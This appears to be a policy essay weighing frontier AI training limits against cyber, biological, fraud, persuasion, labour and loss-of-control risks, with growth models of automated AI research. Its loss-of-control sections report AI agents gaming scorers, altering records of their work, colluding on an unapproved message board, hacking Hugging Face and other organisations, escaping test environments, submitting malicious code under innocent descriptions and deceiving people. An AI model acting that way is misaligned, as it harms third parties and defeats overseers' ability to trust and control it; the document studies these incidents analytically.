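If everyone stopped training beyond today's frontier, defenders would keep their restricted models while public models caught up. According to a forecast on jyn.dev, an open-weight model will be as strong as GPT-6 Astra by the autumn of 2027. That would be a large step for attackers, since Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits, and GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%. Defenders would have no newer model to move to and would lose their head start within a year or so. Slower progress probably wouldn't help much either, according to jyn.dev, because attackers would still eventually be able to exploit the flaws that remain.

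But under a limit, attackers would have no stronger model to move to either. Once defenders had fixed the flaws that the strongest existing models can find, attackers with equal models would find little in the same code, and defenders could check new code before releasing it. Without a limit, defenders keep their lead, but every few months a stronger model finds more flaws before the old ones are fixed. Maintainers have more than 4,000 unpatched reports from Anthropic alone. Time to catch up would probably help them more than another model that finds bugs.

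This argument is weaker if future models would be much better at the slow parts of defence, such as reviewing patches, testing them on old equipment and rewriting outdated programs in languages that prevent common kinds of flaw. A limit would prevent those improvements. But Mythos Preview can already do some of this work, and nobody has shown that power stations are slow to install updates because they lack a better model.

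The effect also depends on where the limit is set and whom it binds. A cap as low as MIRI's would be better for defenders than a limit at today's frontier, because it would keep most public models from catching up while vetted defenders kept using the closed ones. But it might rule out special versions such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, if making them took more post-training than the cap allows. A limit on American companies alone would be the worst case for defenders, since foreign developers could overtake those companies.

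Banning the use of today's strongest closed models would be a different policy from limiting frontier training. jyn.dev argues that such a ban would take away defenders' most powerful tool just when they need it most. That is a good reason to let vetted defenders keep using existing models, as MIRI's draft does, but it has little bearing on whether to train new ones.

### Why biology is different

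A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then send a fix to hundreds of millions of machines. In biology, a person who works out how to make a virus more dangerous may still not know how to protect anyone from it.

In his July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei disputed the claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and wanted testers to examine the question before companies release models. He worried that biological defence would lag years behind attack, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, as an example of how long defence takes even in the best case.

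The history of those vaccines supports his claim about defence. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. Trials, manufacturing and vaccination took nearly all of that time. A better model might have shortened the design by a few days. Stronger AI might also speed up trials and manufacturing, but a five-month lead, which let Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws, would barely get a vaccine into its final trials.

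Delay helps defenders more in biology than in software, and a limit on frontier training hinders them less. Governments could use the extra time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build vaccine factories, none of which requires a frontier model. But a limit at today's frontier would let public models reach whatever biological ability closed models already have. If closed models can already help a novice make a weapon, which some companies could not rule out in 2025, only a limit low enough to keep public models from gaining that ability would give governments the extra time.

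## Harms that grow with the number of AI systems in use

Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs one model with enough knowledge, and a thousand more copies of it would add little. A fraudster gains more from running many models cheaply than from having a cleverer one, because models already write convincing messages. Job losses also depend on the number of AI systems in use, and on how much people let those systems do without approval.

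### How many agents the chips can run

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which run more agents for the same amount of arithmetic. Li expects growth to slow.

Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how many AI agents the available hardware could run. They used forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many chips companies can make, because this memory is the part in shortest supply. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once. If these chips ran today's strongest models day and night, they would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With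 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which needs much less computing, they could run about 1.9 billion agents and supply as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are already public, so no training limit would lower the larger figure. But both figures are closer to upper bounds than to forecasts. Builders may not finish the data centres in time, and Li and Bye say that demand may not grow fast enough to use so many agents. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much less than an hour of a person's.

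### Fraud at volume

At Z.ai's launch price for GLM-5.3, writing 10,000 words of messages to a victim costs about six cents. Having the model reread the conversation before each reply adds to this, but the total is still tiny compared with a wage. Fake pictures have also become harder to recognise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

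How much extra fraud this causes is unclear. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted scams are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but GLM-5.3 had been public for only a few weeks by then.

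A training limit would not reduce this kind of fraud because the models used for it are already public. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices have fallen for any other transformative technology.

### Persuasion, and who is listening

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters, professional canvassers and others across almost 19,000 conversations. This held even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much money for a children's charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to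 write at human speed and length.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of British political issues, found that between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion caused by talking with an AI remained after a month.

The participants in these studies had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21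 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. The result covers one policy over eight weeks, so it doesn't show whether a company or government controlling a popular chatbot could achieve more over several years and many subjects. One percentage point can also decide a close vote. But running ten times as many copies would hardly change the result, since each user's attention is limited.

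Campaigns have also struggled to get people to engage. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American campaign that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. Only 1.7% replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 170 to 340 conversations of that length. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject attracted much engagement from real audiences.

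A limit on frontier training would do little to reduce the risk from AI persuasion, because models are already persuasive enough and their influence is limited by how hard it is to get people to listen. The risk could still grow as people choose to spend more time with AI, and Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled.

### Work that models cannot yet do

Billions of hours of agents' work would replace employees only if the agents did the work well enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested models on real work tasks, and none, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it would expect of an employee. A training limit would matter here because it would keep models from becoming good enough at many more tasks.

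RAND, an American research institute, models two extreme economies. In one, AI remains a tool that makes workers more productive. In the other, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Today's economy is between the two, and a halt to frontier training would probably keep it from moving as far towards the second.

Limits on frontier training would slow job losses in work that needs better models, but losses would continue in work that existing models already do well. Companies would keep building scaffolding and adapting existing models to particular jobs, although MIRI's cap on post-training would slow the larger adaptations. Falling prices would also make it worth using AI for tasks where a person is cheaper today. The limits would only postpone job losses, though workers and governments might use the time to prepare.

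### Agents in crowds

Some accidents happen because many automated systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several percent and back up within about half an hour. The trading programs were far simpler than any language model, but they were dangerous because they were fast and numerous and could trade without human approval.

AI agents add new ways for this to happen because they can talk to each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests how far one agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another, using both closed models and open-weight ones such as Kimi K2.6. The agents in OpenAI's July incident cooperated in their attacks. A developer who tests one agent at a time may miss such behaviour, and no developer can test an open-weight model with every agent it will interact with.

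A training limit would leave this danger largely in place, because companies could keep connecting existing agents and giving them more to do. But it might make the danger easier to study, because companies now replace their models every few months, and researchers barely have time to learn how one generation behaves in large groups before the next arrives.

### Losing influence without a revolt

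In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI turning against them. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. An employer needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, organisations that don't use it fall behind those that do. As AI replaces people, organisations have less and less reason to respond to anyone's wishes.

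These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to get laws that suit them, and a government that gets most of its tax revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore its voters. No single step has to look like a disaster, but Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

One reason for doubt is that people can keep influence after others stop needing their work. Pensioners in democracies often have a great deal of it. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day and who can strike or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society in which hardly anyone has the power to do either.

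Some of these harms can arise without stronger models. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in inferring cause and effect from data analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants, who didn't know this, followed the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, against 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

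Both options were defensible, so the specialists were not wrong to agree. The effect matters more when many people use the same model. A thousand specialists working alone would favor different options, but if they all used copies of one model, most would probably favor the same one, and their written reasons would often not show why.

A lasting halt could prevent much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues warn about, since institutions would still need people for whatever models can't do. Amodei's form of pacing would help less, because disempowerment could happen even if every model passes its safety checks and does what its users want. Neither policy would stop people from letting today's models make more of their decisions.

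### Ord's argument about inference

The philosopher Toby Ord explained a further weakness of training limits in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A threshold in FLOP makes sense if a model's ability depends mostly on the computing used to train it. That was roughly true for years, but a model's ability now also depends on how much inference its user pays for.

A developer can train a model that stays under the threshold and make up some of the difference by using more computing at inference, when people run the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the gains from this extra computing have been particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Regulators can't judge a model's full ability from the size of its training run, because users decide later how much inference to buy. They also can't easily detect the extra computing, because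 a company can spread inference over many data centres.

Developers can also use inference to train models. Ord describes a developer who lets a model work on problems for a long time, trains it to reach the same answers more directly, and then repeats the process. A training limit can stop this only if it counts the computing used to produce the answers.

Yet Ord's argument also suggests that harms of scale may be smaller when an AI system needs a lot of inference to do its best work, because the same chips can run fewer copies of it. People who download a model's weights still have to pay for that inference. By Li and Bye's estimate, giving each DeepSeek agent ten times as much computing would cut the number of agents the chips could run from 1.9 billion to 190 million. They would still supply the hours of about 800 million full-time employees, eight times the number of American knowledge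 workers.

### Moving chips from training to inference

A training limit could make some of these harms worse, because chips no longer used to train models can run more copies of them. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it moved all of its computing to inference, it could run about twice as many copies. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold last year. At that rate it doubles about every five and a half months, so the switch would bring the harms forward by that much at most.

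The actual effect would probably be smaller. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A limit on only the largest runs would leave many of those experiments in place, while MIRI's treaty would free more chips because it also restricts research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only about 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If all three divided their chips as OpenAI did, a complete switch to inference would move 10 to 15% of the world total.

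Customers would probably use the extra capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted a compute shortage soon, especially for agents working on long tasks. More chips for inference would ease that shortage and lower prices, so more companies could afford to use agents for more of their work.

The change in what companies can sell may matter more than the chips. A company that can't offer a better model next year can still grow by selling more copies of this year's model at lower prices and letting them do more on their own. But investors might pay for fewer new chips if they no longer expected better models.

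Governments have more control over these harms than over misuse, even when the weights are public. Criminals ignore rules on using a downloaded model, but most organisations that replace staff with agents, or let agents make decisions, are legitimate businesses and public bodies. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines still has to obey banking law. Rules on which decisions need a person's approval would apply to these organisations with or without an agreement to limit training.

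## Whether loss of control is a risk of the frontier

Rules that require a person's approval for certain decisions work only if AI agents follow them, and loss of control starts when agents don't. How far loss of control is a risk of the frontier depends on how often models act against their instructions and how much harm they can cause when they do.

### Tendency and ability

Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities, or skills, from its propensity, or inclination to misbehave. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who compiled a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, want developers to assess both before agreeing on red lines.

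The more generally capable a model is, the more harm it can do, almost by definition. A model that can repair a company's servers without help has most of the skills needed to break into them. However badly a model behaves, it can do little damage by hacking if it can't build a working exploit.

A model's tendency to misbehave depends more on how its developer trains it. In reinforcement learning, an automatic check usually decides whether the model earns its reward. If a shortcut also satisfies the check, training reinforces the shortcut, and the model may then look for others. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. Developers can write better checks and train models not to cheat, so a stronger model may cheat less than the one before it.

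Among older models, the rate of harmful cheating rose and then fell as capability increased. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a study of how cheating spreads from one kind of task to another, included tasks in which a model could cheat only by doing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated on fewer than 10% of these tasks, its successor Claude Sonnet 4 on more than half, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fewer than 10%.

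### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests that Z.ai later ran on GLM-5.3. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for the AI safety group Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

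Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that other agents were running at the same time. Roughly 1,200 agents ended up on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

Within hours the agents had a method that would have produced a passing answer to any task. They hesitated to use it because the test's published description led them to expect a check on how they had found each answer. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as the investigators know. They tried to fool the automatic scorer and to alter the records of their own work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

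The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined it. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and less often that they wanted to steal the answers. Some noted that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while at least one decided it was malicious and stayed out.

The agents did all this to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, writes that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, since they aimed most of their tricks at the scorer. They are very different from the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear, which would have lasting goals of its own. They had no apparent interest in power, but large numbers of them still attacked a real company because doing so might help them with an assignment.

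The incident probably overstates how often agents would do this in ordinary work. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, and the investigators estimate that about 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Britain's AISI saw its most striking case on a test that it had accidentally misconfigured and made unsolvable. A model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. But people also give agents impossible tasks at work, usually without knowing it.

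It is also unclear how typical the main model involved was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators could not run the prototype, and OpenAI limited them to seven questions about a few weeks in June and July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

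Loss of control also requires that people can't stop the systems, and there is little evidence on that. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators don't know why so many ended then, and their investigation didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its own researchers from using it, which nobody could do with a model whose weights are public.

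### Incidents before and since

OpenAI has published several accounts of agents getting out of control. A few days before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it reported that an unreleased model had left its test environment without attacking another company. SecurityBuzz's *AI Models Keep Breaking Their Own Rules* pointed out that this was one of the models later involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models also hacked four other organisations. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May and that the intrusion into its own infrastructure had continued after 13 July.

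Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. In August AISI reported more cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models, including hacking a website and deceiving real people online. Nobody had told the models in AISI's tests to stay off the internet, and AISI could not say how far an agent understood that it was acting in the real world (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major companies.

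At least one case involved an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), citing the American company Frontier Security, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government cyber-testing environment.

These reports can't show whether open or closed models misbehave more. Companies that look for incidents and publish them will seem to have more, and nobody is collecting records from copies of Kimi K3 on private servers. Tests that run many models on the same tasks are a better way to compare them.

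### How often models cheat

The widest such comparison appeared in December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

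| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

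The strongest models cheated least, and in two families the newer model cheated much less than the older one. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the ranking of the top models means little, but they are too narrow to account for a gap between 1% and 40%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that all four open-weight models tested, including ones from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, cheated more often than the best closed models. But two closed models cheated more often than any of the open-weight ones, so keeping weights secret doesn't prevent cheating. A developer's training methods seem to matter more.

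Other tests find no link with capability, or the opposite one. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on some hacking tasks, and stronger models did not clearly try more or less often. AISI attributes this to differences in training. All five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

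AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in fully simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra made supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment more often than two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block them, to see what the model would attempt.

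The GPT-6 result and Gray Swan's can both be right, because Gray Swan gave agents everyday chores, while AISI gave them hacking tasks, where attacking a target is part of the assignment. OpenAI may also have changed its training between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests support the claim that misbehaviour need not grow with capability, but they don't show that it will shrink.

Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks. Without a warning, cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes, and only one model never cheated. A strict warning that cheating meant failure cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more after a warning than without one.

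### Public models misbehave more and can do less

Developers could probably bring future public models down to the rates of the best closed ones if they tried, but a public model's behavior also depends on whoever modifies it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety test of an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence about the versions in use. People fine-tune the original, merge it with other models or put it inside an agent, and nobody tests the result before it runs.

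People can also make a public model worse by accident. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated on kinds of tasks they had not seen in training. A company could get the same result by fine-tuning a public model on its own work with careless checks.

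How much this matters depends on whether minor cheating leads to worse behavior. Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment, but Yudelson and Ivanov found cheating without egregious misalignment. The question is open, and it matters more for stronger models, since a weak model is less able to carry out bad intentions.

The gap in hacking ability between one generation of models and the next was recently very large. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose design had passed a security review and which contained no deliberately planted weakness (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed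 every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

GLM-5.3 completed fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would very probably fail on Zero Energy too. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer and might do better. If the harm an uncontrolled agent can do depends on getting into well-defended systems, GPT-6 Astra could do harm in September that public models probably could not.

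If Gray Swan's rates held everywhere, the worst open-weight model would cheat about 55 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra would still be more dangerous per task if its average lapse did more than 55 times the damage. That is far-fetched for deleted files but plausible for break-ins, because GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the network that Astra entered every time, and the worst cases account for most of the damage. Even a low rate adds up when a company runs thousands of agents. At 0.8%, about 160 of 20,000 runs would involve cheating.

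Public models can also run in large numbers, because anyone can start a copy, and no company sees all the copies. July's attack needed hundreds of agents working together for days. Hardly any private user could afford that with a large public model today, but a hosting firm or a well-funded company could, and the price is falling.

### Closed models are easier to watch and harder to test

A closed model is less worrying than an equally capable public one mainly because its company can control it. How much that helps depends on how well the company uses that control, and in July OpenAI's agents traded messages for days after doing something similar in training since May.

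Test results may be less reliable for stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The same problem weakens Gray Swan's encouraging results. The company keeps its questions private, which stops models from memorising them, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

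Asking a model about its own cheating is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models said their cheating was wrong less than half the time when asked about it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Checking by hand is also becoming impractical. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI supplied free, to review around 1,300 very long transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did much of the reading. In one case that LessWrong readers pointed out, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The AI system that summarised the episode failed to say plainly that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second one suggested that the first may have been too harsh. The investigators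 saw no sign that either was lying, but people who rely on AI to monitor AI need to know that it can be this lenient.

Public models are easier to study in that outside researchers can inspect their internals, retrain them and repeat an experiment as often as they like, as Yudelson and Ivanov did. No outsider could do this with OpenAI's prototype.

### What a training limit would and would not change

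A training limit mainly restricts how capable models become. If it stopped the next step at the frontier, no one would build an agent as far beyond GPT-6.2 Astra as Astra is beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an agent is the concern behind Amodei's warning that the same misalignment with greater capabilities could have been catastrophic. Public models can't make the limit pointless for this risk, because no one has yet built the systems it would prevent.

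A limit on frontier training would also remove a danger that rules on releasing models miss. The prototype behind most of the July attack was never for sale, and agents had set up message boards while still in training. A rule that applies only once a company wants to publish or sell a model would have come too late for both. Only limits on training, or outside supervision of training and internal use, can address harm that a system causes inside its developer's data centre.

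But during a halt, companies could keep running models released around the same time as the prototype. They could still start tens of thousands of agents at a time with models that sometimes attack things they shouldn't, and a training limit wouldn't make companies monitor those agents more closely. The extra time could help if developers spent it training models not to cheat and improving monitoring. AISI points out that researchers reported this kind of cheating in frontier models more than a year ago and that reliably removing it may not be easy.

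The level of the limit also matters for loss of control. Under a limit at today's frontier, public developers could still catch up with GPT-6 Astra. Public models would then have its hacking ability, along with whatever tendencies their makers, or anyone who modified them, had left in them. If those models still cheated in 17 to 44% of runs, worse-behaved and unsupervised systems would have today's frontier abilities. A cap as low as MIRI's would largely prevent this.

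The low cap could also block safety work, because training a model to stop cheating is post-training too. A fix that needed more computing than MIRI's cap allows would be illegal, even if its only purpose was to make an existing model safer. The drafters could exempt such work, but inspectors would have to tell it apart from training that also makes the model more capable, and reinforcement learning often makes a model both safer and more capable.

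Neither version covers systems that become more dangerous without a large training run. Better scaffolding can make a system more dangerous to some extent, and so can more copies working together, as in July. The gap would be largest if existing models could do AI research well enough to produce far stronger systems without exceeding the limit.

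## Whether open-weight models can start automated AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two opposing views of where this research feedback loop leads. Some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control, while others see the use of AI in research as routine.

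A training limit can stop a loop of automated AI research only if the loop needs large training runs or models that only frontier companies have. danielms argued in November that open-weight models can't start such a loop, because they are too weak and organisations behind the frontier have too few chips. The standard economic model of technological progress is a good way to test the claim about chips.

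### The growth model

The model gives the speed of progress at any moment:

progress rate = constant × (research effort)^λ × (software level)^−β

The software level is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves by an equivalent amount. The progress rate is the software level's percentage growth per month. λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since ten times as many researchers get less than ten times as much done when some of them try the same things. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find once people have found the easy ones.

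When people do the research, progress slows down unless companies keep hiring. When AI does it, better software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more of them. Research effort is then the software level multiplied by the number of chips, and the formula becomes:

progress rate = constant × (chips)^λ × (software level)^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one, and progress accelerates without any new chips or people. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows, though it may stay fast for a while.

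*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with AIs that write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of AIs that the chips can run, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first of these and four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so progress is slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

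The ratio of λ to β is called r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, based partly on image recognition, where it was about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling all the research ever done would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to keep progress from slowing.

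Tadepalli also criticizes the standard model for treating enough copies of a weak AI as equal to one strong AI. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo the researcher who led OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI can do only some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency rises and the share of tasks left to people shrinks, both quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development rather than today's.

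A third estimate gives more reason to doubt that AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would happen if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since companies introduced coding agents is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

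### Whether chips are a bottleneck

So far the formula includes only the chips that run AI researchers. Research also needs chips for experiments, most of which involve training test models. If good researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, a company with many AI researchers can keep making progress on the chips it has. If they can't, the AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

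*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far researchers and computing can replace each other. It looks at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their money between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024 as the prices of both changed. The result is an elasticity, where a value above 1 means the two can replace each other fairly easily and 0 means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing for experiments.

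The estimate was 2.58 when it counted all research computing, and approximately 0 when it counted only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The results differ because computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown so quickly.

The answer depends almost entirely on which of these results is right. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates under the same condition as before, that λ is larger than β. If it is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find over time, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

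Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which result is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no figures for research computing. They assumed that research computing was always a third of what a company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed a lot, their second result could be badly wrong.

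Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn a lot about large models from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI researchers could also check experiments for bugs beforehand, stop failing ones early, and concentrate on fine-tuning and scaffolding, which need less computing. Eth and Davidson concede that small experiments may become less informative as the best models grow. Researchers would then need larger experiments, so reducing the computing needed for an experiment of a given size would not help much.

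### Two projects with the same model

If two projects run the same public model with the same methods, but one has a hundredth of the other's chips, the smaller project progresses 100^λ times more slowly, according to the formula.

Parrack estimated that an American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.5. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, and that a larger project takes three months to double its software level while a smaller one, ten times slower, takes 30. Since λ is larger than β, both projects speed up, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. The larger project's next two doublings take 2.8 and 2.6 months and the smaller project's take 28 and 26, so the smaller project remains ten times slower at every stage.

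The table shows how long the first doubling takes for other values. The three-month figure is only an illustration, and β does not affect the ratios.

| Chips compared with the larger project | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
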